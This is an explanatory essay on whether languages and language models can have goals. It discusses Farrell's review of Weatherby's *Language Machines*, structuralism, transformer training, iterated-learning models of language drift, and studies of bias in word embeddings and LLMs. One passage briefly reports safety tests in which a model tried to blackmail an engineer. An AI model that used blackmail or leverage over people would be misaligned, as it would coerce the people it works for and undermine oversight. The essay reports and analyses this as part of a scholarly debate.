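# Can a system of signs have goals? Bias, intentionality and agency in languages and language models

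## The argument that languages have biases but no goals

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They produce text a fragment at a time, using statistical regularities from an enormous body of human writing. Some researchers fear that such systems, as they grow more capable, will pursue aims of their own and do great harm on the way. Others reply that the fear mistakes what kind of thing a language model is, and one form of that reply comes from literary theory. Henry Farrell (2025), in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, put it in a few lines. Languages, wrote Farrell, a political scientist, "can most certainly have biases, but they do not and cannot have goals". The same goes, in his view, for the mathematical models of language inside ChatGPT. English may be to blame for plenty, but it will never wake up and resolve to make paperclips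 of its speakers. (The paperclips come from a thought experiment of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine with the sole aim of making them uses up everything else in the world, people included.)

Farrell defines neither "bias" nor "goal". A bias, in the sense his argument requires, is a consistent tendency in a system's outputs, whether or not anything aims to produce it. A goal is harder to define, but the paperclip machine illustrates the general idea, since it is trying to bring about a particular outcome.

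### Whose claim it is

Farrell was reviewing *Language Machines* (2025) by Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University and directs the Digital Theory Lab there. The sentence about biases and goals is Farrell's own. It comes directly after a quotation in which Weatherby mocks people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Farrell was also cautious about speaking for the book. He said he recognised perhaps 40% of its references to other authors and warned that he might have made big mistakes.

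Weatherby's interviews from the same summer help distinguish his claims from Farrell's. In *Language and Image Minus Cognition*, Manley (2025) asked him about the book's thesis that language models have separated language from cognition. Weatherby told Manley that people who fear superintelligence are trying to survive "an event that is not occurring". His wording was closer to Farrell's in Write On! Radio's *Leif Weatherby* (2025). He said that so-called agentic AI has no agency unless people cede theirs to it, and that they are handing their decisions to "effectively a bureaucratic process". His example was a US government health report with invented citations that nobody had checked.

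Weatherby scorns fears of AGI and denies that models have agency, but he doesn't argue in either interview that models lack goals because languages lack them. That inference is Farrell's, or at least Farrell's way of spelling out what he took the book to imply. Other readers took it much the same way. Introducing *Reckoning with the Mindless Speech of AI*, a podcast with Weatherby, the host of Robots for the Rest of Us starts from the premise that the models have no minds or intentions and concludes that nobody need argue about whether they will kill us.

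### Saussure and Jakobson

Weatherby builds on structuralism, which treats a language as a whole whose parts get their meaning from one another. Structuralism goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Course in General Linguistics* was published in 1916, after his death. For Saussure, a sign consists of a signifier (the sound or written form) and a signified (the concept that goes with it). The pairing is arbitrary. Nothing about sheep makes "sheep" the right word for them, and other languages use different words.

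Saussure also argued that each concept in a language is defined by its differences from the concepts around it, rather than existing ready-made in the world for languages to label. *Are Large Language Models Operationalizations of Saussurean Structure?* (Forster, 2022) quotes his example of French *mouton*, which can mean the same as English "sheep". English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat, and French does not, so *mouton* and "sheep" differ in what Saussure called value, the place a word holds among the other words of its language. Similarly, he argued that if French lost the verb *redouter* (to dread), its content would pass to its neighbours *craindre* and *avoir peur*, which also express fear. When Farrell calls a language a system of signs, he means, like Saussure, a set of signs whose meanings depend on their relations to one another.

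Saussure also separated *langue*, the language as a system that its speakers share, from *parole*, the particular things people say with it. When a woman shouts "Get out!" because she wants somebody to leave, both her shout and her purpose belong to *parole*. Her words come from the English she shares with her hearer, but it is hard to think of any goal that English itself has when she uses them. Farrell's remark about English and paperclips is about *langue*, though he does not use the two French terms.

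Forster, an English professor, thought that language models might amount to calculating a *langue*. His evidence came mostly from an older technique, word embeddings, in which a program represents each word by a few hundred numbers that it works out from the words occurring nearby. These numbers are meaningful only in how they differ from those of other words. In the standard demonstration, taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Forster easily reproduced this, but when he tried bulldog minus dog plus cat, he got "cat" followed by meaningless strings such as "myoot" and "js04bb". The match with Saussure was therefore less consistent, in embeddings of that generation, than the standard demonstration suggests. Better evidence for the match is that two networks that start from different random numbers and train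 on the same texts tend to end up with the same relative values, as the philosopher Pete Wolfendale notes in *Computation and its Connotations*, his review of Weatherby. Forster concluded that large language models are an odd combination of *langue* and *parole*.

Weatherby also relies on the structuralist Roman Jakobson, who connected the study of language with the new mathematics of communication in mid-century America. Farrell recounts that Jakobson once found the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output scheme still on the blackboard in a Harvard lecture hall and stopped his students from wiping it off, because linguistics had exactly the same problems. Weatherby takes from Jakobson the idea of the poetic function. An utterance can do several jobs at once, such as pointing to something in the world or getting a hearer to act. It performs the poetic function to the extent that its effect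 depends on its wording, through rhyme, rhythm and repetition. Jakobson's stock example was the campaign slogan "I like Ike", which conveys almost nothing about Eisenhower and gets its force from three syllables that echo one another.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises every vector using the others. It does this by a mechanism called attention. At each position the network computes a weight for every token up to that point, according to how relevant the token is to the present one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In this way the vector for "it" can pick up information from a noun many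 lines back. After dozens of such rounds the network assigns a score $z_w$ to every token $w$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

After "Beware of the", a language model assigns a high probability to the token "dog", a lower one to "step" and almost none to most of the vocabulary. The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

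A transformer can take account of only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and the probabilities for the next token depend on nothing outside that window. This makes it a Markov chain of finite order. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1956 that no such process could handle the ways in which English builds sentences. Capping the length of a sentence could solve the problem, but the resulting grammar would be too complicated to be of any interest. In the comments on the newsletter copy of Farrell's review, *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi took Chomsky to mean that it would be of no interest for understanding how humans use language. On that reading, the fluency of language models does not refute Chomsky. Weatherby replied in the same thread that nobody had yet specified, in concepts or in numbers, how human language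 differs from the output of a "Very Big Markov Chain".

Training sets the network's weights, the numbers inside it. In pretraining, the network runs over existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Formally, it minimises $-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over the whole collection. On Write On! Radio, Weatherby said that this collection contained 6 to 10 trillion tokens for the leading models of mid-2025. In post-training, the company trains the model further, often by reinforcement learning, towards responses that people prefer or that pass some check, such as having the right answer to a mathematics problem. Companies also train on documents written for the purpose. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, has a "constitution" of some 25,000 words, which, as Robots for the Rest of Us explains, describes the values and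 behaviour that the company intends. Ordinary conversations do not change the weights. A user therefore always queries a snapshot of recent written language, as Weatherby observed to Manley. Weatherby was pleased to find that Saussure too had preferred to study a language at one moment rather than through its history.

### Text without an author

Weatherby's central claim is that language models produce real language without anyone intending to say something. In pretraining, engineers do not give the network a grammar, and in the basic case they do not show it the things that words name. It learns how tokens relate to tokens in text. Since the network still produces fluent and meaningful prose, he argues, relations among signs must be enough to generate it. He complains that most theories of meaning assume a "ladder of reference", which *the third Yes*, an essay on his reading of Saussure,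 describes as a climb from word to concept to world. Weatherby told Manley that the system as a whole comes first instead, and that it makes naming a rock or one's mother possible.

As part of his evidence, he said in the same interview that neither people nor software can reliably tell a model's prose from a person's, and that his own university switched off its plagiarism checker almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. He takes this to show that the models have captured language "along its most essential axis". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a failure of detection, which concerns only the text and not how it was produced, though a structuralist will answer that language is found in the text itself.

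Weatherby said on Write On! Radio that a 2019 demonstration first caught his interest. OpenAI gave its model GPT-2 an opening about scientists who find unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued it as a science news report, with quotations from researchers and descriptions of the animals, which it gave four horns. The genre mattered more to Weatherby than the horns. GPT-2 had mastered the form of a news report while getting unicorns wrong. He saw this as an example of the poetic function, because attention relates the parts of a text to one another, which makes the text coherent first and accurate second, if at all. He therefore proposed, as Farrell quotes, that LLM should stand for "large literary machine".

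The same mechanism accounts for biases. In one of Farrell's favourite passages, Weatherby asks a model about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a work of German critical theory, and gets a decent answer. He then asks about a book by his colleague Matthew Handelman on Adorno, who co-wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. The model repeatedly states that mathematics is "socially constructed", which is not Handelman's view. Weatherby guesses that a question combining critical theory with mathematics produces this phrase because scholars in the field very often assert it when they discuss mathematics, and far-right writers on "cultural Marxism" often cite the same idea as proof of critical theory's relativism. He calls such clusters semantic packages. Farrell admits that the explanation is somewhat speculative, but it shows how a system could be consistently biased without anyone intending it.

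By Farrell's account, Weatherby still gives intention a role, because he distinguishes poetry from poems. Poetry is language in new forms, which the system makes available, and it is all a model can write. A poem is a deliberate arrangement that "unites poetry with an intention", and only a person can write one. Presumably a poet who builds a sonnet around four lines from a chatbot's output has written a poem, even though she didn't write all of the poetry in it, because she supplies the purpose, as the woman who shouted did.

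This argument leads easily to scorn for AGI. Fears of AGI rest, in words that Farrell quotes, on an implicit "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave", the line with which the computer HAL defies an astronaut in the film *2001*. On Write On! Radio, Weatherby applied this to safety tests in which a model had tried to blackmail an engineer. One of his students found the result worrying because it was hard to see where in the training data a machine could have picked that up. Weatherby replied that it is the most common science fiction story about AI. This is a good explanation of where the behaviour came from, but it does not establish whether a system that reproduces the story in a test would also act it out with a real mailbox.

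### Objections and replies

Several readers thought that Weatherby had dismissed intention too early. The linguist Emily Bender, one of his main targets, holds that a model's output is not real language because there is no intention to communicate behind it. In 2021 she and her co-authors named such systems "stochastic parrots". A commenter on Farrell's post who signs as MisterMr, and who studied semiotics at Bologna when Umberto Eco was there, recalled that structuralists had reached a similar view on their own. Eco's early example of a code was a device that reads the water level behind a dam and sends a signal. His later books are about readers' guesses at what a writer intends, because even simple sentences turned out to require them. Another commenter, Chris Bertram, gave the example of Rousseau, who dedicated his second *Discourse* to Geneva in glowing terms. A reader can misunderstand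 the dedication because the same words could express sincere admiration for a city Rousseau had badly misjudged or sarcasm about one he knew all too well.

Weatherby regards all appeals to intent as a retreat. He told Manley that Bender falls back on intent now that machines can do the rest, and he uses the term "remainder humanism" for the general habit of insisting that humans do whatever machines do, but better or more truly. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, also treats communicative intent as a secondary property of language. He swears early in the review, then asks readers whether grasping what he meant to communicate was really all that concerned them. The joke is fair, but Rousseau's dedication is harder to dismiss. Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't undermine Farrell's claim that a language by itself has no purposes, because it attributes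 purposes to writers and speakers.

A separate complaint concerned reference. A commenter called JPL pointed out that linguists use the word for how language connects to the world, not for links between words inside a text. On this view a machine can produce a sentence, but its meaning has to come from a human user. A reader of the newsletter copy went further, saying that models make things up because they have no grounding in the world, and that signs that signify nothing are not language anyone can rely on. In the same thread of *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, Shalizi answered with a biography of himself that ChatGPT had written in early 2023. It gave him a false birthday, an upbringing in Cleveland, where he had never been, and a degree from Yale, which he had visited once. But he could be sure the biography was wrong only because its sentences meant something.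 That seems right, and it supports Weatherby on meaning, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable.

The most developed criticism is Wolfendale's, in *Computation and its Connotations*. He agrees that models learn language as a system of signs, but thinks the book neglects inference. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red things without a single mistake still does not know what "red" means, because it does not grasp that red things are coloured or that they are not green. Understanding a word is largely knowing what follows from it. It also involves moving from perception to language, as when somebody looks out of the window and reports rain, and from language to action, as when somebody hears the report and picks up an umbrella. In Wolfendale's view, language models do not separate what a word implies from what it merely calls to mind, and so they have been better at style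 than at logic. He also speculates that "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may be learning to separate the two, and that reinforcement learning on checkable results may help them improve. He describes this as a movement from the pre-cognitive to the cognitive. This speculation matters more for Farrell than for Weatherby. If it is right, a theory of signs alone would describe earlier models better than later ones.

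In a comment on Farrell's post, Kenny Easwaran liked the comparison with a pure system of signs for the models of 2017 to 2023. But he noted that by 2025 developers were also training assistants to connect text with images, audio and video, and were using reinforcement learning to get them to reach verifiable answers in mathematics and computing. The reinforcement learning in particular seemed to him to connect words with the things people use them for, not just with more words. Nobody in the thread responded to this point. A few weeks earlier, Weatherby had told Manley that additions such as "safety" are non-linguistic and fit very awkwardly with the model's mathematical and linguistic core. He also said that systems combining text and images need a theory that does not exist yet. He therefore acknowledges the additions but treats them as foreign to what he is describing.

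Some complaints concern the book more than the argument. Kirschenbaum notes that it draws its examples only from English and German and leaves out aphasia and other speech disorders, from which Weatherby might have learned something about how language can separate from the mind. Bill Benzon, another commenter on Farrell's post, was unimpressed by Farrell and Weatherby's shared idea that models are a cultural technology. He wrote that it labels the models without addressing the big question of what internal structure lets them answer as they do. Benzon was not writing about goals, but his objection is relevant to them, because anyone who wants to rule out a feature in a network will eventually want to know what the network does contain.

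### The argument in steps

Farrell makes his case in a handful of sentences and leaves part of it unstated. In full it needs five premises:

1. A language is a system of signs.
2. A system of signs can have biases but not goals.
3. A transformer is a mathematical model of a language.
4. If a language has no goals, a model of that language has none either.
5. The harm that people fear from language models requires the models to have goals.

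Premises 1 and 2 together imply that languages can have biases but not goals. This is the remark about English, and whether it is true does not depend on computers existing.

Premises 3 and 4 extend the result to machines, leading to the conclusion that transformers have no goals. Farrell compresses both premises into the claim that "exactly the same is true" of the models. Strictly, he speaks of models of language that transformers produce, so the model is the result of training, and premise 3 simplifies this. Premise 4 is a general principle about models and the things they model, which Farrell relies on but does not state.

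Premise 5 introduces fears of AGI risk. If the feared harm requires goals and transformers have none, then transformers cannot cause it, and people who expect them to are confused about what they fear. Farrell limits this claim to "most" such fears and does not list the exceptions.

A critic can accept some of the three conclusions without accepting the others. Someone who shares Easwaran's doubt that a present-day assistant is still just a model of a language can agree with everything the argument says about English. Someone who thinks that a system without goals could do the same damage can accept the first four premises and remain just as worried.

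## Bias and tendency: how a language can lean one way without a goal

Farrell claims, without defending it, that languages can have biases, and hardly anyone disputes this. But it is not obvious how a language could change steadily in one direction, or make one group of people look worse than another, if nobody is directing it. The answer depends partly on what "bias" means, because people use the word in at least three ways.

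### Lean, prejudice and prior

A kitchen scale that always reads ten grams too heavy is biased in a purely statistical sense, because its errors lean one way. A language is biased in the same sense when its speakers regularly favour one form or combination of words. In English text, for example, "she" appears near "nurse" far more often than "he" does. Farrell's argument depends on this sense of bias.

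In everyday speech, "bias" usually means prejudice, an unfair attitude towards a group of people. Language use can carry prejudice too, but its statistics don't distinguish prejudice from other biases. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) treated prejudice as a special case of bias, distinguished only by its harmful consequences, and a program that counts words has no access to those consequences.

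Statisticians and machine learning researchers also use "bias" for what a learner favours before seeing any evidence. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, represent this preference as a prior, a probability that the learner assigns to each possible language in advance. They suggest thinking of this probability as the amount of evidence the learner would need before adopting that language. The bias could be inborn knowledge of grammar, but a limited memory or habits from other kinds of task would also count.

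These kinds of bias are distinct, but one can produce another. The kitchen scale has no prior, and a child who expects past tenses to end in "-ed" is not prejudiced against anyone. Yet learners' priors can make a whole language favour certain forms, and a program trained on skewed text can acquire something very like a prejudice.

### Drift and the invisible hand

The American linguist Edward Sapir gave the classic description of a language with a direction. In *Language* (1921) he wrote that language moves through time "in a current of its own making", which he called drift. His main example was "whom". He predicted that within a couple of hundred years not even the most learned jurist would say "Whom did you see?", because "whom" conflicted with several patterns in English. Other question words, such as "what" and "where", have a single form. English speakers also expect an object form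 like "him" to come after the verb, while "whom" usually comes at the front. Sapir thought drift could even continue in parallel after two languages had separated, as in English "foot" and "feet" and German *Fuß* and *Füße*.

Sapir explained drift through the choices of individual speakers, although it can sound like a force that drags them along. In his account, individuals vary in how they talk, and other speakers unconsciously take up some of the variations and ignore the rest. The variations they take up happen to add up in one direction. He said less about why so many people would make similar choices.

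In *On Language Change*, published in German in 1990, the German linguist Rudi Keller uses Adam Smith's idea of the invisible hand to explain how languages change. People who pursue their own ends can bring about a result that none of them intended. For example, people cut across a lawn to save a few steps, and after a few months they have worn a path that nobody set out to make.

Keller used the same reasoning to explain why German words for women have tended to lose status. In medieval German, *frouwe* meant a noblewoman and *wîp* meant a woman of any rank. Today *Frau* is the ordinary word, and *Weib* is mostly an insult. Keller attributes this to gallantry. A man who wants to be polite but isn't sure which word to use is safer with one slightly too grand than one slightly too plain. Once most men do this most of the time, the grand word becomes the ordinary one and the old ordinary word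 begins to sound rude, even though the men meant to be courteous.

This is a systemic tendency, a direction in which a whole system moves because of how its parts interact, whether or not any part intends it. In Keller's account, speakers have goals, but none of them intended what happened to *Weib*. People do sometimes change a language on purpose, as when a ministry reforms the spelling or campaigners persuade newspapers to write "chair" for "chairman". In those cases, the goal belongs to people who are easy enough to identify, not to the language.

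A more serious worry about invisible-hand explanations is that they are easy to make up after the fact. If *Frau* had lost prestige and *Weib* had gained it, somebody could probably have explained that too. It helps to have a model in which the result follows from stated assumptions.

### The mathematics of iterated learning

Iterated learning is such a model. A learner hears some utterances, works out which language probably produced them and then speaks that language to the next learner, who does the same. Griffiths and Kalish analysed what happens in the long run if the learners use Bayes' rule. After hearing data $d$, such a learner gives each possible language $h$ the probability

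$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the prior and $P(d\mid h)$ is the chance that a speaker of $h$ would produce $d$. The result is the posterior probability.

Take a language with two past tenses of "dive". Learners start with a slight preference for "dived", with a prior of 0.6 against 0.4 for "dove". Speakers produce their own variant 90% of the time and the other one by mistake 10% of the time. Each learner hears a single utterance from a single speaker. A learner who hears "dived" gives it the posterior probability

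$$\frac{0.9\times 0.6}{0.9\times 0.6+0.1\times 0.4}\approx 0.93$$

and one who hears "dove" still gives "dived" a probability of $0.06/0.42$, or about 0.14.

Suppose that learners sample from the posterior, so that a learner who gives "dived" a probability of 0.93 adopts it 93% of the time. Someone who learns from a "dived" speaker then becomes one with probability $0.9\times0.93+0.1\times0.14$, about 0.852. For someone who learns from a "dove" speaker the figure is about 0.222. If a share $x$ of one generation says "dived", the share in the next is therefore

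$$x' = 0.852\,x+0.222\,(1-x)$$

which stops changing at $x=0.6$. If nobody says "dived" at first, the share goes to 22%, 36% and 45% in the first three generations and is above 59% by the tenth. If everybody says it, the share falls to 85% and then 76%, and it is close to 60% by the tenth generation too.

It is no accident that the share settles at the prior. Suppose that the languages in some generation already occur in the proportions of the prior. Learners will then hear each possible $d$ with probability $P(d)$, and the chance that a learner adopts $h$ is

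$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h)$$

because the chances of all the things a speaker of $h$ might produce add up to one. So the prior reproduces itself. A standard theorem about Markov chains adds that the process reaches this state from any start, as long as learners can sometimes end up with a different language from the one they learned from. (If speakers never made mistakes and the two languages had nothing in common, everybody would copy the first speaker for ever.) The first speaker's habits enter the process once, as Griffiths and Kalish explain, while the prior acts again on every learner.

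The result changes if learners pick whichever variant is likelier instead of sampling. With 10% errors, a learner who hears "dived" picks "dived" and a learner who hears "dove" picks "dove". Everyone copies what they hear, mistakes go equally often in both directions, and the share settles at 50%. The preference for "dived" has no effect at all. With 45% errors a single utterance is such weak evidence that even after hearing "dove" a learner gives "dived" a probability of $0.27/0.49$, or 0.55. Every learner therefore picks "dived", and the share reaches 100% in one generation. (They go on saying "dove" by mistake 45% of the time, so a visitor might not notice that the matter was settled.)

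Nobody mixes up their past tenses 45% of the time, but there is a more realistic way to get a similar result. Suppose that errors stay at 10% and half of what learners hear is no help, perhaps because the speaker used the present tense. A learner with no evidence falls back on the prior and picks "dived". If $s$ is the proportion of unhelpful utterances and $\varepsilon$ the error rate, Griffiths and Kalish's formula for the long-run share is

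$$\frac{s+(1-s)\,\varepsilon}{s+2(1-s)\,\varepsilon}$$

and here it comes to 92%. The prior does not appear in the formula. With these errors, any preference for "dived" between 50% and 90% leads to the same 92%, so a preference of 51 to 49 does as much as one of 60 to 40.

| How learners choose | Errors | Unhelpful utterances | Long-run share of "dived" speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the posterior | 10% | none | 60% |
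| Sample from the posterior | 45% | none | 60% |
| Pick the likelier variant | 10% | none | 50% |
| Pick the likelier variant | 45% | none | 100% |
| Pick the likelier variant | 10% | half | 92% |

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, concluded that passing a language from person to person can turn learners' weak preferences into strong regularities in the language. Universal features of language are therefore not safe evidence of strong constraints in the mind, although they are usually treated as such. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* goes further and suggests that a constraint's strength may be unrelated to how common its effects are across the world's languages.

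Without any preference for "dived" in the learners, there would be no reason for the language to lean that way, but we cannot work out how far it will lean from the learners alone. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* considers the objection that the modeller simply built the outcome into the learners, and answers that in simulations the outcome also depends on how much data passes from one generation to the next. The table shows this too, since all five rows have the same prior.

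Experiments with people add some evidence to the algebra. In the experiment in *Iterated Learning* (2007), participants learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers, and the chains drifted towards the relationships that people find easiest to learn, as the theory predicts. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments with small invented languages that varied unpredictably, as English would if people switched between "dived" and "dove" at random. Each learner reproduced most of the variation, but it gradually disappeared as the language passed down the chain. The participants were adults and the tasks were fairly easy, so the variation should have survived if people tend to preserve it.

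Real communities are more complicated than chains. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that the outcome no longer neatly matches the prior once learners listen to several speakers instead of one. When people with different priors share a chain, the stronger preferences tend to prevail, a result that *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* summarises as "extremists win". These complications make it harder to predict where a language will end up, but they don't involve anyone trying to bring about that outcome.

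### What word embeddings pick up

In the examples so far, the lean came from the learners. A program that starts with no bias about nurses or flowers can also pick one up from its training text. The best-known demonstration uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers that Forster compared with Saussure's system.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology to word embeddings. In the original test, people sort words into pairs of categories as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Most are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists take the difference in speed to measure how closely people associate the ideas. In place of reaction times, Caliskan and colleagues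 used the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors, which is larger for words that occur in similar contexts.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and $A$ and $B$ two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. The association of a single word $w$ with $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

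and the size of the effect is the difference between the two sets of targets, in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std\,dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

The largest possible value is 2. Caliskan and colleagues used a widely used set of embeddings that others had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and took their word lists from the original psychological studies.

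The embeddings showed every human association that the team tested. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment on 32 people. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41, against 1.17 in people), and male names were associated with career words and female names with family words (1.81, against 0.72 in people). In a separate comparison, how strongly each of 50 occupation words was associated with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States.

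The two sets of effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the variation is between people in the human studies and between words in the embeddings. So 1.81 against 0.72 does not mean that web text is more sexist than the public. The occupation result also illustrates why it is hard to remove the prejudice and leave everything else. The lean towards women in the vector for "nurse" is accurate information about who works as a nurse, but a program that sorts job applications could use the same numbers to discriminate.

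Caliskan and colleagues thought the findings might apply to people too. They argued that researchers should check whether a person simply absorbed a prejudice while learning the language before explaining it by what the person was taught or by the institutions around them. They offered the idea that people absorb prejudice this way as a hypothesis to test. If it is right, a prejudice could pass from one generation to the next without anybody wanting to pass it on, much as the preference for "dived" does.

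### Resnik on whether the bias can come out

According to the title of the 2016 draft, such programs "necessarily" contain human biases. The published title dropped the word, but the computational linguist Philip Resnik makes a similar claim in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025), arguing that harmful bias is an unavoidable consequence of how developers now build these models.

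Resnik begins with pretraining. To predict human text well, a model has to capture much of what lies behind the text, including how people think, and in Resnik's words "a lot of what's in people's heads sucks". He then asks what could separate the bad parts from the good. Nurses work in healthcare, often wear blue at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first of these is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two just happen to be true. Acting on the last, by assuming that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, would usually be offensive. All three appear in text as patterns of words that occur together, and training a model to predict text gives it no basis for distinguishing them.

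Many of the patterns are hard to find because they are indirect. Resnik gives the example of *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae. Writers rarely mention the two together, but both often occur near "outnumbered", which is enough for a model to connect them. Modern networks build further connections on such connections, so a prejudice may rest on a long chain of associations, none of which looks objectionable on its own.

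Resnik expects post-training to help only up to a point. Raters disagree about what is harmful, norms change, and developers penalise the model for moving too far from what it learned in pretraining, since it can otherwise produce gibberish that scores well. He compares attempts to remove bias to squeezing a balloon, and cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models which described African Americans flatteringly when asked directly still showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American dialect.

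Bai and colleagues found a similar split in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid bias. In one test, the models went through a list of words such as "salary" and "wedding" and wrote one of two names, Julia or Ben, after each. The tests found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, even though the models mostly gave unobjectionable answers to direct questions about the same groups. Newer models have replaced those eight, so the size of the effects may well have changed.

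Resnik's formal definitions are less convincing than his examples. He measures bias as

$$B=\frac{1}{D\big(P(o\mid a)\,\|\,P(o)\big)}$$

where $D$ measures how far the probabilities of the outputs $o$ change when the system takes account of its input $a$. On this definition a lender who turns everyone down has infinite bias, which seems reasonable, but so does one who ignores the applications and tosses a fair coin. His measure of harmful bias compares the outputs with what they would be if the system could not use forbidden information, such as an applicant's race, and again takes the inverse. This looks like a slip. A system that made no use of the forbidden information would show no difference between the two and would therefore count as infinitely harmful. Fortunately, nothing else in the argument depends on the formulas.

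Resnik prints several objections from early readers and replies to them. One reader asked for evidence that biased models do damage outside the laboratory. Resnik searched and admits he found surprisingly few systematic studies, but he thinks signs of potential harm should be enough for caution, as they are with a new drug. Others objected that people are biased too. He answers that we know roughly what to expect from human prejudice after long experience of it, but know little about what to expect from a model. He adds that people can change a model's design.

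The most important objection is that models might learn the distinction after all. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that they don't, and asks doubters for a counter-argument or for evidence beyond a model's own answers. That puts too much of the burden on the doubters. Human text contains dictionaries, complaints about stereotypes and arguments over whether to assume that a nurse is a woman, and a network that learns indirect connections could learn from these too. The dialect and name tests show that prejudice often survives training, but not that a model can't tell a definition from a stereotype. Resnik has a strong case that a model trained to predict human text will be biased unless somebody intervenes, which is all Farrell's argument requires. His case that no intervention can succeed is weaker.

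### Models that learn from models

Some systems are more biased than the data they learned from. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites an example from image recognition, in which models trained on gender-biased pictures showed a larger bias than the pictures did. That example involved a single step from data to model, but developers now also train models on text that earlier models wrote, which makes a chain much like the one with "dived" and "dove".

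*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren et al., 2024) makes the comparison explicit by treating language models as Bayesian learners in a chain. The theory predicted some of what happened when one model's output became the next one's input, including the growth of slight biases. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models on text from their predecessors. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced an increasingly narrow range of text, an effect that became known as "model collapse".

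Griffiths and Kalish noted in 2007 that one can interpret the usual way of training neural networks as picking the most likely hypothesis rather than sampling one. If that holds for language models, they belong in the lower rows of the table, where the outcome can be much more lopsided than the prior. But the comparison is loose, because a company that trains on model-written text normally mixes in human writing and filters out bad examples. Fresh human text keeps pulling the chain back towards human usage. Filtering can push it in a direction the company has chosen, and the chain then serves the company's goal.

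### Adaptation without an aim

Linguists who study iterated learning sometimes describe languages as if they were solving problems. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, call linguistic structure "an adaptive response by language itself" to the difficulty of getting through a narrow bottleneck, since a learner hears only a small sample of what can be said. If every meaning had its own unanalysable phrase, any phrase the learner missed would be lost. But when speakers build phrases from reusable parts, a learner who has heard "red boat" and "blue car" can produce "red car" without having heard it. In simulations, languages without such structure acquire it over the generations.

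The simulation contains only learners who guess at a language and then speak it, although this does look like a language finding a way to survive. Learners garble the patterns that are hard to learn and pass on the easy ones intact, so the easy ones accumulate. Smith calls this cultural selection for learnability, and like natural selection it can produce a well-adapted result without foresight.

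The sampling learners are a harder case because their share of "dived" speakers reaches 60% from any starting point, whether speakers make 10% errors or 45%. Reaching the same outcome under different circumstances is one of the usual signs of a goal. The learners even give less weight to what they hear when speakers are less reliable, but each does so to guess one speaker's variant correctly. If errors rise to 45% and the learners still assume 10%, the share falls from 60% to 54% and stays there, because no learner tracks the share and nothing else in the system restores it.

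## Intentionality: whether signs are about anything without a speaker

A person's desire for coffee is about coffee. One could therefore defend Farrell's claim that a system of signs cannot have goals by arguing that signs are not about anything without a speaker. English contains the word "coffee" but does not think about coffee. If the text a language model produces is also not about anything, then perhaps nothing in the model is directed at any outcome.

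Weatherby could not use this defence as it stands, because he holds that models write meaningful language without intending anything. But many philosophers who deny that models have minds base their arguments on it.

### Original and borrowed aboutness

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), the philosopher Franz Brentano argued that every mental state has an object, as a fear of spiders is about spiders. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, which is a confusing name because it doesn't mean intending to act. A fear of spiders has intentionality even though it is usually involuntary. The object doesn't have to exist, so a belief in Atlantis has intentionality too. Brentano thought that physical things, such as stones, lack it.

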